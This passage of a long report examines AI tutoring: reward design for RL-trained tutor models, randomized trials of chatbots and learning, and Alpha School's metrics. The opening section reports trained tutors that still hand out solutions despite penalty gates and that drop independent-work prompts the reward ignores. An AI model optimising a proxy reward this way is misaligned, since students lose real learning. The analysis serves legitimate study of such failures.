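EDUARDO's penalty for failing the gates is easier to set than TutorRL's penalty. In TutorRL, telling raised the main part of the reward, so the penalty had to outweigh that increase, and the right size varied from problem to problem. In EDUARDO, telling and hinting lead to about the same gain, and the researchers could use the same penalty for models of every size. A conversation with a gain of 0.25 earns up to 0.25 if it passes the gates and −0.2 if it fails.

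Still, the gates did not stop the tutors from handing over solutions. The 4-billion-parameter tutor did so in almost a third of conversations even with the full method. The largest version, with 27 billion parameters, did so in 9 percent, the same as before training. A 14-billion-parameter model improved most, from 98 to 32 percent. Its average gain rose only from 0.19 to 0.21, another sign that the simulated gain depends little on teaching quality.

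### Independent work falls to zero

The reward specifies no teaching techniques except the ones it forbids, so changes in the tutor's behavior show what the training favored. In the largest model, explaining fell from 18.5 to 3.9 percent of teaching moves, and supplying answers fell from 15.5 to 2.2 percent. Guiding questions rose from 23.2 to 41.4 percent, and requests for the student to justify an answer rose from 9.0 to 21.8 percent. Many teachers would welcome these changes. They also suit the test, because a student that justifies an answer writes down reasoning it can still use after the tutor's messages are removed.

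After training, the tutor also stopped asking the student to work independently altogether. Good teachers gradually withdraw their help, partly so that students learn to start a problem without being prompted. The benefit appears on the next problem or the next week, but EDUARDO's reward covers only a single conversation and the test right after it. Within that period, letting the student work alone takes time that the tutor could use to ask another useful question.

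This could mean that Lena does well as long as someone asks the next question but doesn't know how to begin on her own. The test wouldn't reveal this, because she would still have her notes from a similar problem.

A designer could train the tutor over a series of problems and give the reward only after the last one. That would make training slower and more expensive, when a typical run already takes 10 to 12 hours and involves about 25,600 conversations. A longer series would also make it harder to tell which of the tutor's messages had helped. A simpler option is to leave independent work to the outer loop, which chooses the next problem. The language model would help Lena with one equation, and the program would then give her another with the chat switched off.

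### What a simulated student leaves out

The student in EDUARDO is Llama 3.1, a language model from 2024 that solves about 28 percent of the variants without help. The researchers didn't tell it to act confused, so its mistakes are real. But the researchers point out that it lacks a person's working memory, emotions and childhood misconceptions. A tutor trained on a single student may also adapt to that student's weaknesses, so they recommend training with several students.

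The simulated student also doesn't learn in the usual sense. The model doesn't change during the conversation, and it does better afterwards only because it can read its own notes. The reward therefore measures how useful those notes are a moment later, which is closer to performance than to learning.

Macina and colleagues list other limits. They tested only mathematics, on problems very similar to the ones the tutor had taught. The reward gives the tutor no incentive to encourage a student, and encouraging remarks stayed at about 2 percent of its moves. They compared the four versions using one model size and one training run each, so another run might give somewhat different figures. On outside benchmarks, most of the trained models taught better than the models they started from, but those tests relied on simulated students or short excerpts from recorded conversations.

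No one has tested whether real students learn more with EDUARDO or TutorRL. Researchers could do this without a complicated reward by randomly assigning students to a version with the gates or one without them, then giving everyone a paper test a month later. If the students who were given solutions did worse, the gates would be preventing a real loss that tests with the simulated student can't measure.

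## What trials find when students are tested without the tutor

Several research teams have recorded how well students do during practice and then tested them without help. The two results often conflict, and one of the clearest examples comes from an experiment without tutoring software.

### Mixed and blocked practice

Rohrer and Taylor (2007), in *The Shuffling of Mathematics Practice Problems Boosts Learning*, taught college students to find the volumes of four unfamiliar solids. Some students practiced one solid at a time (blocked practice), and the others worked on all four in random order (mixed or interleaved practice). During practice, the blocked group got 89 percent of the problems right and the mixed group 60 percent. On a test a week later, the blocked group got 20 percent right and the mixed group 63 percent.

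Rohrer and Hartwig (2023), in *Spaced and Interleaved Mathematics Practice*, explain that students who practice one kind of problem know which method to use before they read the question. Suppose Jo runs 1/4 of a kilometer. If Mo runs 1/2 a kilometer farther, a student has to add to find Mo's distance, but if Mo runs half as far, the student has to multiply. A problem set devoted to adding fractions gives students no practice in making that choice, which they have to make on an exam.

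The 2007 experiment was small, but a much larger classroom trial had a similar result. Researchers randomly assigned 54 seventh-grade classes to mostly blocked or mostly mixed worksheets, which contained the same problems in a different order. After about three months, every student did the same mixed review. On an unannounced test a month later, the mixed classes averaged 61 percent and the blocked classes 38 percent. Some blocked practice may still help when a skill is new, and Rohrer and Hartwig suggest that weaker students may need more of it.

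Tutors that keep a student in one unit until the student masters it use blocked practice by design. If a company tried both of the 2007 schedules and kept the one that produced more right answers during practice, it would choose blocked practice, which led to a test score of 20 percent.

A mastery rule would lead to the same mistake. If a student needs three right answers in a row on each solid, the formula for runs gives an average of about four problems at 89 percent accuracy and nine at 60 percent. The blocked students would appear to master the material with less than half the practice.

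### Two chatbots in a Turkish high school

Students who practice with a chatbot can also do better in practice and worse on the test. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024), published in PNAS in 2025, describes an experiment with nearly 1,000 students at a large Turkish high school. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, the experiment ran in fall 2023 in about fifty classes in grades 9 to 11, over four 90-minute math sessions. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students practiced, and then they took a test without books or computers.

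The researchers randomly assigned classes to one of three conditions for the practice period. One group had only its textbook and notes. The second had GPT Base, which worked much like ordinary ChatGPT. The third had GPT Tutor, which ran on the same model but had instructions to give hints instead of answers. Teachers had also supplied it with the correct solutions and common mistakes. KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests* gives these results:

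| Chatbot | Practice score compared with no chatbot | Test score compared with no chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor | 127% higher | About the same |

These percentages are relative. If students without a chatbot solved 30 of every 100 practice problems, students with GPT Base would have solved about 44 and students with GPT Tutor about 68. If students without a chatbot also scored 30 percent on the test, students who had practiced with GPT Base would have scored about 25 percent.

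Students who used GPT Tutor learned no more than students with a textbook, and GPT Base harmed learning. A company that judged the three conditions by practice scores would still rank GPT Tutor first by a wide margin, GPT Base second and the textbook last.

*Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an earlier version of the paper, concludes that students tried to use the chatbot as a "crutch". But copying may not explain the whole loss, because GPT Base solved only about half of the practice problems correctly and some of its explanations were wrong. GPT Tutor had the correct solutions and withheld them from students, so the trial can't show which of these differences prevented the harm. Today's models make far fewer mistakes in school mathematics, which would reduce the harm from wrong explanations but make copying more rewarding.

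In surveys, students who had used GPT Base didn't think they had learned less, and those who had used GPT Tutor thought they had done better on the test than they had. A school that relied on a satisfaction survey would have missed both the harm from GPT Base and the lack of benefit from GPT Tutor.

### More mastery, the same test scores

In the Hamilton County experiment, reported in *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned more than 6,000 students to practice with or without the three-in-a-row rule. Separately, they assigned half the students an AI tutor that gave hints and guided them through their mistakes. The other half saw only a worked solution after an error.

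Each student practiced one of two topics. About a week later, everyone took a test with two questions on each topic, so a student's score on the topic she hadn't studied showed how well she would have done without practice.

Among students without the AI tutor, the mastery rule raised the share who reached three correct answers in a row on the first exercise by 28.7 percentage points. Students also did 4.6 more questions on average and spent 6.7 more minutes on the exercise. But they got only 1.2 more answers right, or about one for every four extra questions, so much of the extra practice probably consisted of repeated errors.

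The rule had no detectable effect on the test a week later. Practice itself helped a little. Students without the rule or the AI tutor did about 5 percentage points better on the topic they had practiced than on the other one, and students under the rule gained about the same amount. Oreopoulos and colleagues can't say whether the extra students who reached three in a row did so through lucky guesses, familiarity with the questions or knowledge that soon faded. In any of these cases, the program would have reported far more mastery without a detectable increase in learning.

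Students who had the AI tutor worked more slowly and finished fewer questions, but they needed fewer attempts to reach a right answer after a mistake. Under the mastery rule, they also scored about 3 percentage points higher than students without the AI tutor on the test question that matched the first exercise, though this gain was only marginally significant. If the gain is real, a dashboard that counted finished questions would have ranked the better version lower.

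### The Maryland trial

The University of Maryland tested its own AI assistant before offering it to all 40,000 students. In fall 2025, researchers randomly chose 15 of 30 instructors to add it to their courses, which ranged from English to biology and enrolled 2,379 students. The assistant ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o and answered questions from materials the instructor selected.

*The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement* (Liu, Sweet and colleagues, 2026) reports that access to AI tutoring lowered final grades by 0.37 SD in comparisons between sections of the same course. It also lowered participation on the course website, such as quizzes, discussion posts and submitted assignments, by 0.90 SD. The estimated loss in grades was more than twice as large for students whose parents hadn't attended college as for other students. Homework scores did not improve,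 so this trial, unlike the one in Turkey, found no boost in assisted work.

A later version, *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, reports a drop in grades of 0.29 SD across all courses, which is statistically significant only by a weak standard. It also reports that about 74 percent of student requests sought information, explanations or solutions, 11 percent involved practice or test preparation, and less than 1 percent asked for feedback on the student's own work.

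Brendan Bartanen, an education professor, doubts that the assistant caused such large effects. In *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?* (2026), he points out that only about 15 percent of the students who had access used it, and about 40 percent of those users had a single session. Students in most courses hardly used it. He also objects to calling it tutoring, because only two instructors ended the term with the assistant set to guide students toward an answer instead of giving one.

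Arithmetic supports his doubts. If the assistant affected only the 15 percent of students who used it, they would have had to lose an average of about 1.9 SD to lower the overall average by 0.29 SD. A loss that size would move an average student to about the 3rd percentile, which isn't believable for a tool that many users opened only once.

The assistant could have affected students who never opened it. An official AI tool might have made students feel freer to use ChatGPT, or led instructors to run their courses differently. But the two groups of instructors may also have differed by chance. With only 15 in each, a few strict graders could shift the average, and an instructor who set fewer online quizzes would lower recorded participation with or without the assistant.

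Final grades are also a weak test of unaided learning, because they usually include work done with help available. Palmer (2026) reports in *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers* that the provost told Inside Higher Ed the study produced no clear findings, and the university has held off on a wider release. The provost's assessment seems fair. The trial gives no reason to expect a benefit from offering such an assistant, but it is poor evidence that AI tutoring harms students.

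### Homework and exams in central China

A much larger study, *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026), followed students who chose their own AI tools. It used 30 months of school records for 26,811 students in grades 7 to 12 in one county in central China. In a June 2025 survey, students reported when they had first used generative AI. About 80 percent had used it by then, compared with almost none in 2022. The most popular tools included Doubao and DeepSeek, which are general chatbots, not tutors.

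Because students started at different times, the researchers could compare changes in their scores with changes among students who never started. This method is called difference-in-differences:

effect = (users' score after − users' score before) − (non-users' score after − non-users' score before)

On a scale where 100 is the average before AI use, exam scores fell to about 80 within six months among students who started using AI and stayed near 100 among those who didn't. The estimated effect of AI use is therefore a drop of about 20 points relative to students who didn't use it. Over the same six months, users' homework scores rose by 18 percent and their average time per assignment fell from 64 to 45 minutes, so a teacher who saw only the homework records would have thought these students were learning faster.

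The losses on entrance exams built up more slowly, which makes sense because those exams cover several years of material, and students who had recently started using AI had learned most of it beforehand. Among students who had used AI for at least two years, scores were 24 percent lower on the high-school entrance exam and 18 percent lower on the college entrance exam.

Monthly exam scores fell by 1.4 standard deviations, enough to move an average student to about the 8th percentile. Strömberg and colleagues explain that averaging seven to nine subjects makes the spread of scores unusually narrow. Measured against the spread in a single subject, the loss is about half that size, which is still very large for education research.

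The students weren't randomly assigned, so something else could have caused both the AI use and the lower scores. A student who loses interest in school, for instance, might stop studying and start using a chatbot in the same month. The researchers reply that such collapses should also have appeared in 2022 and 2023, when few students had AI. Among students who weren't using AI, they found only five whose scores fell by more than 20 percent over six months. Users and non-users also had nearly identical scores before the users started. These checks make loss of interest an unlikely explanation for most of the effect, though they can't exclude every other cause.

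Another weakness is that students reported their starting dates from memory, sometimes years later. Teachers told them to check when they had registered for each tool, but nobody verified that they did. Scores didn't begin to fall before the reported dates, as they should have if many students had given dates that were too late. The entrance-exam results are less certain than the monthly ones because each student took those exams only once or twice and the researchers couldn't check for earlier trends.

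About 81 percent of users finished their homework much faster than the fastest non-users and still got high marks, which suggests that the AI did it for them. These students account for most of the loss. Users who spent as long on homework as non-users had similar exam scores. Those users may be more conscientious in ways that their earlier scores don't reflect, so this result doesn't show that AI is harmless if students keep working.

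### Trials with better results

Other trials have found gains on tests that students took without the software. One of the largest evaluated Cognitive Tutor Algebra I, a course that combined textbook lessons with about two days a week on the tutor. John Pane and colleagues at the research organization RAND randomly assigned 147 middle and high schools in seven American states to adopt the course or keep their usual one, and published the results in 2014.

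In the first year, high-school students did no better than students in the comparison schools. In the second, they scored 0.20 SD higher, enough to move a student from the 50th to the 58th percentile. Teachers may have needed a year to learn how to use the course, but the trial can't show whether this explains the difference. The software came with a new textbook and teacher training, so the trial also can't show how much of the gain came from the software itself.

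ASSISTments produced a similar gain with less computer time. In a trial in 43 Maine schools, published in 2016, seventh-graders used it for homework their teachers chose, usually for less than ten minutes a night. Students saw at once whether an answer was right, and teachers received a report on the class's errors. These students scored 0.18 SD higher on a standardized test at the end of the year. A later trial in North Carolina found a gain of about 0.10 SD on the state test a year after students had stopped using the program, although the pandemic interrupted the trial.

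The strongest result for an AI tutor comes from a physics course at Harvard. Kestin and colleagues, in *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (2025), compared lessons with an AI tutor to classes where students solved problems together with instructors' help. Hendrick (2025), in *The emerging evidence on AI tutoring*, stresses that this is a demanding comparison because such classes have long outperformed lectures. The 194 students took one lesson each way and learned about twice as much from the tutor, in less time. But the trial covered only two lessons, and students were tested right after each one.

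Stanford SCALE's *Research Notes* describes a trial by Google and Eedi Labs with 165 British secondary-school students. An AI system called LearnLM drafted replies to the students, and a human tutor checked each one before sending it. After a session with LearnLM, students solved 66 percent of the first problems they met on the next topic, compared with 61 percent after a session with a human tutor alone. With so few students, the difference is uncertain.

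In *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025) gave 334 university students a textbook chapter to study for an exam with rewards for good results. Students who also had an AI tutor scored 0.23 SD higher on average than those who had only the text. Students who could use the tutor from the start scored 0.21 SD higher than those who had to read on their own first, although the researchers had expected the initial reading to help.

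### What the successful designs have in common

In most of these trials, the tutor was part of a planned course or lesson. Teachers chose the homework in ASSISTments and the problems in the Goblins study. The physics tutor at Harvard worked from solutions the instructors had written, and human tutors checked LearnLM's replies. Students also usually had to attempt a problem themselves, and the help they got was based on their attempt. In Maryland, by contrast, the assistant was optional and most students ignored it.

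This is only a pattern across studies that also differ in subject, student age and length. Most of them compared a whole package with ordinary teaching, so they can't show which part mattered. Successful trials may also be more likely to be published, especially when the developer runs them.

Some trials did vary a single feature, and their results on withholding help were mixed. GPT Tutor withheld answers, and its users learned no more than students with a textbook. Oreopoulos and colleagues suggest that GPT Tutor's users may have lost interest once they realized it wouldn't give them the answer. Fischer and colleagues found that a restriction meant to protect students' own effort made the tutor less useful. In Hamilton County, the AI tutor seemed to help more when students had to get three answers right in a row, perhaps because this gave them a reason to understand their mistakes, but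 the estimate is too imprecise to rely on.

The students' goals may explain part of the disagreement. The students in Fischer and colleagues' study were preparing for an exam with a reward, so they gained nothing by letting the tutor do the work. The Chinese students could get higher homework marks in less time by letting the chatbot do it. If that is the main difference, the same unrestricted chatbot could help the first group and harm the second, and limiting the answers it gives would matter most where the school gives credit for the practice itself.

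### Retention, motivation and distress

Even trials that test students without the tutor often do so too soon. The trials in Turkey and at Harvard tested students right after the lesson, and Hamilton County's tested them after about a week. The North Carolina follow-up is a rare exception, testing students a year after they had stopped using ASSISTments. Testing too early could hide a benefit as well as a loss. In China, the full effect on entrance exams took two years to appear, and mixed practice often looks worse than blocked practice at first. Stanford SCALE's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* finds that AI tools reliably improve students' work while they have access, but that results are mixed when students work alone.

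Few trials measure whether students want to keep learning. *A Randomized Controlled Trial of GenAI Tutors on Student Learning* did, in a university marketing course, and found no significant difference in students' interest, confidence in their abilities or performance. Researchers at the University of Massachusetts Amherst compared a section of 29 economics students who could use AI with guidance to a section of 28 who couldn't use it. The university reports that engagement and confidence rose but exam scores didn't. The classes were too small to rule out a modest effect on scores, but the result resembles the one in Turkey, where students with GPT Tutor thought they had done better than they had.

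Trials of tutors measure distress even less often. In Hamilton County, some students under the mastery rule never got three correct answers in a row before the class ended. The researchers recorded students' progress, answers, recovery from mistakes and test scores, but not their frustration or anxiety.

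## Alpha School, a school run on software targets

Alpha School, a chain of American private schools, gives its students about two hours of software lessons each morning and employs adults to motivate them rather than teach the lessons. MacKenzie Price co-founded it in Austin, Texas, in 2014, and the technology billionaire Joe Liemandt later put in $1 billion. Arshad (2026), in *Wealthy parents pay $75,000 for Alpha’s two-hour AI school day*, cites a New York Times count of about 1,500 students on roughly 50 campuses. The evidence on how well the school works consists of scores Alpha has released, state test results from two publicly funded schools that used its software, and conflicting accounts from families, former students and former staff.

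### A morning on the platform

*What if I told you this school had no teachers?*, a CNN investigation by Serfaty, Gaudino and Robertson, describes four 30-minute sessions in mathematics, science, social studies and language, plus 20 minutes on skills such as test taking. Students spend the afternoon in workshops on subjects such as communication and personal finance.

The most detailed account of the software comes from a parent who moved to Austin in 2024 and enrolled three children in Alpha's small school for gifted students. Astral Codex Ten published the parent's anonymous, largely favorable essay as *Your Review* (2025). Each morning, the platform, now called TimeBack, gave each child a list of 8 to 12 required lessons, which the children called their "minimums." A typical lesson was a short video followed by a set of problems. The children did about 80 percent of their academic work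 on IXL, the practice site with the SmartScore. The parent saw no generative AI in the platform and compared it to a checklist that also scheduled reviews. The work took about three hours, including breaks.

Alpha calls the adults in its classrooms "guides." They need a bachelor's degree in any field. *It's pretty dystopian if you think about it* (Riley, 2026) quotes a job posting that reads, "You are not a teacher." Jennifer Gabler, a former math teacher with three children at the Brownsville, Texas, campus, told CNN that Alpha wants "zero teaching from their staff." Alpha says students can also see credentialed specialists for reading, handwriting and learning differences.

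When a student keeps making mistakes, the platform prompts her to book a video call with a remote coach. This is a sensible response to wheel-spinning if a coach is available soon. The reviewer's daughter waited five minutes for one call and two days for another. An anonymous parent told Riley that guides could see whether a child had finished her lessons but not what she had failed to understand. If so, a guide would have had little chance of discovering that a child had invented her own rules, as Benny did.

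The lessons may also be faulty. 404 Media's *Students Are Being Treated Like Guinea Pigs* reports that Alpha uses AI to generate lessons, which, according to internal documents, sometimes did "more harm than good." WFAE's *Investigation finds faulty lesson plans and unhappy students* (2026) mentions illogical multiple-choice questions and includes a statement from Alpha strongly disputing the report.

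Even a few bad questions can sharply lower a student's chance of reaching a fixed score. Suppose Lena has to get 8 of 10 questions right and has a 90 percent chance of answering each fair question correctly. Her chance of passing is 93 percent. If the program marks the right answer wrong on one question, she needs 8 of the other 9, and her chance falls to 77 percent. With two such questions, it falls to 43 percent.

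### Prizes for finished lessons

At the gifted school, a child who finished the day's minimums earned about 10 "GT bucks," worth ten cents each, and more for extra lessons. A hard-working child could make about two dollars a day and spend it on things like stuffed animals or a Taylor Swift sweater. Larger rewards include cash and funding for trips abroad, according to CNN.

Riley (2026), in *The future of education isn't here*, claims that students race through the software to earn points they can spend. To discourage this, the gifted school paid for a lesson only if the student got at least 80 percent of the problems right. A student guessing on ten four-option questions would reach that score about once in 2,400 tries. But the rule doesn't prevent copying, and a student who passes gets paid whether or not she remembers the lesson months later. Alpha tests retention separately, with an exam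 on each grade's material and reviews of questions the student missed.

The prizes changed how much the reviewer's children practiced. For three and a half months before they enrolled, the reviewer tried to get them to use IXL at home for an hour a day, and "it was a fight every time." After they started at Alpha, the children asked for a wireless hotspot at the park so they could do more lessons. New classmates and guides may also have helped, but the software was mostly the same.

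Two of the bonuses could also put pressure on slower students. One went to children who finished their lessons during school hours instead of at home, so children did take unfinished lessons home, although Alpha advertises no homework. The other went to every child if the whole class finished on time, so a child who needed longer could cost her classmates money.

Alpha also sets targets outside academics. To move up a level, the reviewer's children had to complete lists of tasks such as typing 30 words a minute or finishing a 1,000-piece puzzle. Drawing on students' public posts, Riley (2026), in *SPECIAL REPORT*, describes a "boot camp" for new high-school students. The students had to gain 100 followers on Twitter and keep their heart rates within 10 percent of normal while watching videos of their parents criticizing them. The follower count is an especially weak proxy, since a student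 can get followers by asking her relatives. Riley later heard from several sources that Alpha had marked the follower requirement as complete even for students who hadn't met it.

### Cameras and "anti-patterns"

Price has defined an anti-pattern as "an improper use of engaging with the apps." Carl Hendrick, Alpha's chief learning scientist, gave some examples of what the system records to Krudy and Miller, in *Can AI Teach a Day’s Lessons in Two Hours?*, such as whether a student pauses on a question or guesses her way through five multiple-choice options. (Hendrick also wrote the review of AI tutoring research that praised the design of the Harvard trial.)

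The software the reviewer saw in 2025 also used a webcam and eye tracking. After one of the children got 6 of 10 math problems right, the program reported that she had rushed, ignored explanations and spent too little time on the subject. Parents could click on an example and watch the recording of it. This seems useful because a parent could check whether the child had been daydreaming or working on paper.

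Former students interviewed by Riley (2026) in *FOURTH REPORT* describe the monitoring very differently. The students are few and anonymous, Riley chose them and openly opposes Alpha's approach, and Alpha has not answered his questions. Each student had attended for at least a year since fall 2022. One said that workers outside the United States watched students through their computers, and that students couldn't cover the cameras. Another said that the system flagged students who looked away from the screen, and that anyone could "jiggle the mouse repeatedly" and the program would count it as thinking.

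The reviewer's account supports the students' claims about cameras and eye tracking. Only one student made the claim about the mouse, and that student may have used a version that Alpha has since replaced. The claim is believable because such tools easily misread mouse and eye movements. If it is true, the monitoring taught at least one student to look busy.

One former student told Riley about crying every day for two months. Another said that software analyzing facial expressions during speaking practice repeatedly, and correctly, classified the student as sad. Riley cautions that practices differed between campuses and changed often, so these accounts can't show how common such experiences were.

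### Families who left and families who stayed

Alpha's second campus opened in Brownsville, near the Mexican border, in 2022. Serfaty and colleagues saw documents and messages from the 2023–24 school year in which about half a dozen families raised concerns about the teaching model and their children's anxiety. At a meeting with staff in 2023, several parents complained that daily metrics seemed to matter more than learning. Some said their children, sometimes in tears, stayed up late or put in extra hours on the apps to improve their numbers.

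Jessica Lopez withdrew her two daughters in 2024. They had met their academic targets, but she told CNN that an extreme focus on metrics had replaced their curiosity, and that when they moved to a public school she found they had fallen behind. "They were doing what the school wanted them to do," she said. That describes compliance well, but it is one parent's account, and CNN gives no test scores for the girls. A child who changes schools can also look behind because the new curriculum covers topics she hasn't reached yet.

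Alpha denies any link between its schools and anxiety. It says that Brownsville then used a "confusing and ineffective" mix of home and school instruction, and that the old program bears "no resemblance to the school model today." A spokesperson says the families left because the school no longer matched their preferences.

Alpha has probably changed a good deal, since even its critics describe constant experiments. But complaints about hours and stress extend beyond Brownsville's early years. Arshad summarizes a Wired investigation in which guides and parents said students worked late into the night to meet goals. Alpha told The Texas Tribune, in *Alpha School eligible for Texas voucher money despite rejected charter bid* (2026), that CNN's and Wired's reports were inaccurate and that it had given Wired documents contradicting the central claims. It declined to show the Tribune those documents,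 saying the strongest evidence included children's mental health records. That is a legitimate reason, but outsiders can't check Alpha's account without the documents.

Other families are delighted. Gabler's children have attended the Brownsville school since March 2023, including the year when other parents complained. She says her youngest made rapid progress in reading within four or five weeks and chose to do extra work at home. She also says that improvements to the apps have reduced stress, that the school isn't for every family, and that there is still a place for a teacher who understands the material. In an essay on Alpha School's website, a parent writes that the whole family "would be crushed to return to regular school." Alpha chose to publish that essay, but Piper (2026), in *Why parents love a school with bogus numbers*, also found many parents who loved their children's Alpha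 schools even though they knew the marketing exaggerated.

All of this can be true, because the same daily target might take one child 90 minutes and another until bedtime, and their school years would be very different. An anonymous survey of every family, including those who left, would show how many children had each experience.

### How a two-point gain becomes "9x"

Alpha advertises that its students learn twice as fast as others, and has also claimed 2.6 times as fast. The figures come from MAP Growth, a computerized test that millions of American students take up to three times a year. MAP Growth scores are better evidence than a count of finished lessons because Alpha didn't write the test.

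MAP comes with an expected gain for each student, which is the median gain of students in the same grade with the same starting score. Alpha divides the student's actual gain by the expected one:

growth multiple = actual gain / expected gain

A third-grader who reads at an average level might be expected to gain 7 points between fall and winter. If she gains 14, Alpha counts that as "2x." For young children, progress at such multiples is very fast. In the reviewer's example, a third-grader at the 71st percentile in mathematics who grew at 2.6 times the expected rate for a year would reach the 94th.

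The trouble starts with older students, whose expected gains are tiny. Piper points out that a ninth-grader who reads at the 90th percentile is expected to gain only 0.23 points from fall to spring. A gain of 2 points is within normal random variation, but it counts as almost 9x. Peter Naimoli, an Alpha parent, alleges that the company then averages these multiples across students. Here is what happens if it averages the ninth-grader with a third-grader who gained exactly what was expected:

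| | Expected gain | Actual gain | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third-grader | 7 points | 7 points | 1.0x |
| Ninth-grader | 0.23 points | 2 points | 8.7x |
| Average of the two multiples | | | 4.8x |
| Both students' points added together | 7.23 points | 9 points | 1.24x |

Judging by the average multiple, the pair learned about five times as fast as expected, but together they gained only 1.24 times as many points as expected. An extra point raises the ninth-grader's multiple by 4.3 and the third-grader's by 0.14, so the average gives each of the ninth-grader's points about 30 times as much weight. Points lost through bad luck get the same weight, so if the ninth-grader had lost 2 points, the average would have been −3.8x, although neither student would have forgotten much.

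Some of Alpha's groups have been very small, so good and bad luck are less likely to cancel out than in a large group. The gifted school's figure of about 5x came from five students.

Alpha also offers large prizes for doing well on MAP, according to Piper, who isn't surprised that its scores are higher than other schools'. Students elsewhere may have little reason to try hard on a test that doesn't affect their grades. But the reviewer cites other work by Roland Fryer, of the Houston experiment, finding that paying students for higher test scores had no effect. If Alpha's prizes depend on growth, they also give students a reason to do badly in the fall, although there is no evidence that any have done this.

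### How many students reached the goal

In October 2026, The New York Times reported on internal data that Alpha provided. According to Arshad's summary of the findings, 42 percent of students met the 2x goal in both mathematics and reading. From kindergarten through eighth grade, about half missed the goal in mathematics and one in five missed it in reading.

This contradicts the advertising, but it doesn't show that the students learned slowly, because a student who grows 1.9 times as fast as expected still misses the goal. Requiring students to reach the goal in both subjects also lowers the figure. If 50 percent of students reach it in mathematics and 80 percent in reading, and the two are unrelated, 40 percent will reach it in both.

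We can't judge the 42 percent without knowing what share of students at ordinary schools reach 2x. If students' gains follow a bell curve around the expected gain, with a standard deviation of 6 points, about 12 percent of average third-grade readers would gain the required 14 points. About 48 percent of students like the strong ninth-grade reader would reach 2x, because they need to gain only 0.46 points. A 42 percent success rate could therefore be excellent in third grade but ordinary in ninth. Results by grade, compared with those of similar students elsewhere, would be much more informative than one percentage for the whole network.

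Students who started behind did worse. About a fifth of Alpha's private-school students were at or below the national median in mathematics in fall 2025, and 37 percent of that group met the 2x goal by winter. The reviewer had expected the goal to be easier to reach from a low starting point, because average students are expected to gain fewer points than top students. If that is right, the gap is more worrying than the figures alone suggest. These students are also the most likely to get stuck on a mastery rule, and a tutor that gave each child what she needed should help them most.

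### Who attends and what Alpha hasn't released

Alpha chooses its students. Meyer, in *Does Alpha School Work for Regular Kids?*, collected the criteria from application pages and interviews. Applicants attend a trial of at least one full day, or up to five hours for kindergarten, and Alpha looks for children who are "coachable." They must function "within a typical range of ability and independence" and must never have been suspended or expelled. Most also have parents who can pay at least $40,000 a year.

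As with studies of dosage, comparing students who had the same fall score doesn't remove this advantage. Justin Reich of MIT told CNN that it would be fairer to compare Alpha with other expensive private schools. Such schools seldom publish growth scores, so this would be hard to do.

Alpha often cites its Brownsville campus as proof that the model works for poorer children, because the city has one of the poorest school districts in the country and tuition there is only $10,000. But according to a 2024 promotional video, half of the school's students were children of SpaceX employees. An Alpha leader told Texas officials that scores at the campus had risen from 30 to 80 percent mastery across grades. Jennifer Steele, an education professor who examined Alpha's published report for The Texas Tribune, found that improvement only for second-graders.

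Growth scores exclude students who leave before the second test. Suppose 16 students in a class of 20 grow at twice the expected rate and four grow at half of it. The class average is 1.7x. If those four leave before the second test, the average rises to 2.0x even though no student has learned more.

Scientific American's *Alpha School wants AI to teach a billion kids. Should it?* reports that Alpha hasn't released the data behind its claims. Andrew McEachin, who helped develop the MAP system, told the magazine that strong scores may reflect who attends a school instead of what happens there. Victor Lee of Stanford told CNN that Alpha was refusing to allow independent research. Alpha replies that it has hired its own learning scientists and researchers and that its outside critics don't know the model.

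Hendrick argues more broadly that ordinary schools aren't a high standard either, since teachers vary enormously in quality, and that a company can improve software in every classroom at once. These are good reasons to test the software, but they don't show that it works. Greg Kestin, who led the Harvard trial, warns that students who learn and take tests under similar conditions can develop "brittle knowledge" that they can't apply elsewhere. MAP questions are all multiple choice, according to the reviewer, and Alpha's students answer many such questions every morning. A written exam with unfamiliar problems would show whether they can do the same work in another form.

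An early home version is the closest thing to a test of the software alone. Children used the same lessons for about two hours a day, without guides or school prizes, and progressed at about the ordinary rate (1x), which is respectable for two hours of work. This result suggests that much of Alpha's advantage comes from the rest of the school or from its choice of students, though families who teach at home differ from Alpha's families in other ways. Piper, who tried the apps herself, also doubts that they explain the school's success.

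### The same software in publicly funded schools

Unbound Academy, a free online school in Arizona that uses Alpha's software, can't select its students in the same way. Its leaders predicted first-year results in their application to the state. The table shows the share of students who were proficient, using figures that Meyer compiled:

| | Mathematics | English |
|---|---|---|
| Starting level the school assumed | 34% | 40% |
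| Target for the first year | 60% | 65% |
| Actual result, 2025–26 | 10% | 28% |
| Arizona average | 34% | 42% |

These preliminary scores from one year fell far short of the promise, but Meyer acknowledges that the students may have started well below the level the school assumed. If only 5 percent were proficient in mathematics when they arrived, 10 percent would be progress, but checking this requires scores from the start of the year. Unbound also lacks a physical campus, and the reviewer expected it to have one guide for every 20 students, compared with one for every five at Alpha's private schools. The results are therefore a poor measure of what the software can do with full support, though a better guide to what a state should expect from the cheaper version.

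Texas Preparatory School, a charter school in Austin, began using the software when it already faced possible closure over low scores and failed financial audits. An Alpha leader told state officials in May 2025 that 50 to 60 percent of its students were now passing state exams. State records obtained by The Texas Tribune don't support that claim. They show that the share who passed rose only from 19 to 21 percent, and that the share working at grade level fell from 10 percent to zero. The state decided to close the school during the partnership, which probably made it harder for students to concentrate, so the fall may have had little to do with the software.

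Churchill (2026), in *Texas' Education Board Raised Questions About an AI Learning Tool*, reports that at least three Texas public school districts now use the platform, after the state's education commissioner helped arrange pilots. More than 2,600 public school students, including some in South Carolina, were using it by fall 2026, more than attend Alpha's own schools. These public school students don't get the prizes that Alpha's private students get, and their schools can't send them elsewhere if they struggle.

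Houston's district is trying the software at two schools. Its superintendent, Mike Miles, still wants AI among the district's tools, but he told the Times that students had spent more time on the apps than planned, which cut into other activities. The overrun isn't surprising if students have to meet a target before they can stop. Two hours may be enough for strong readers, but weaker readers could lose part of their afternoon.

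## How to audit what a tutor optimizes

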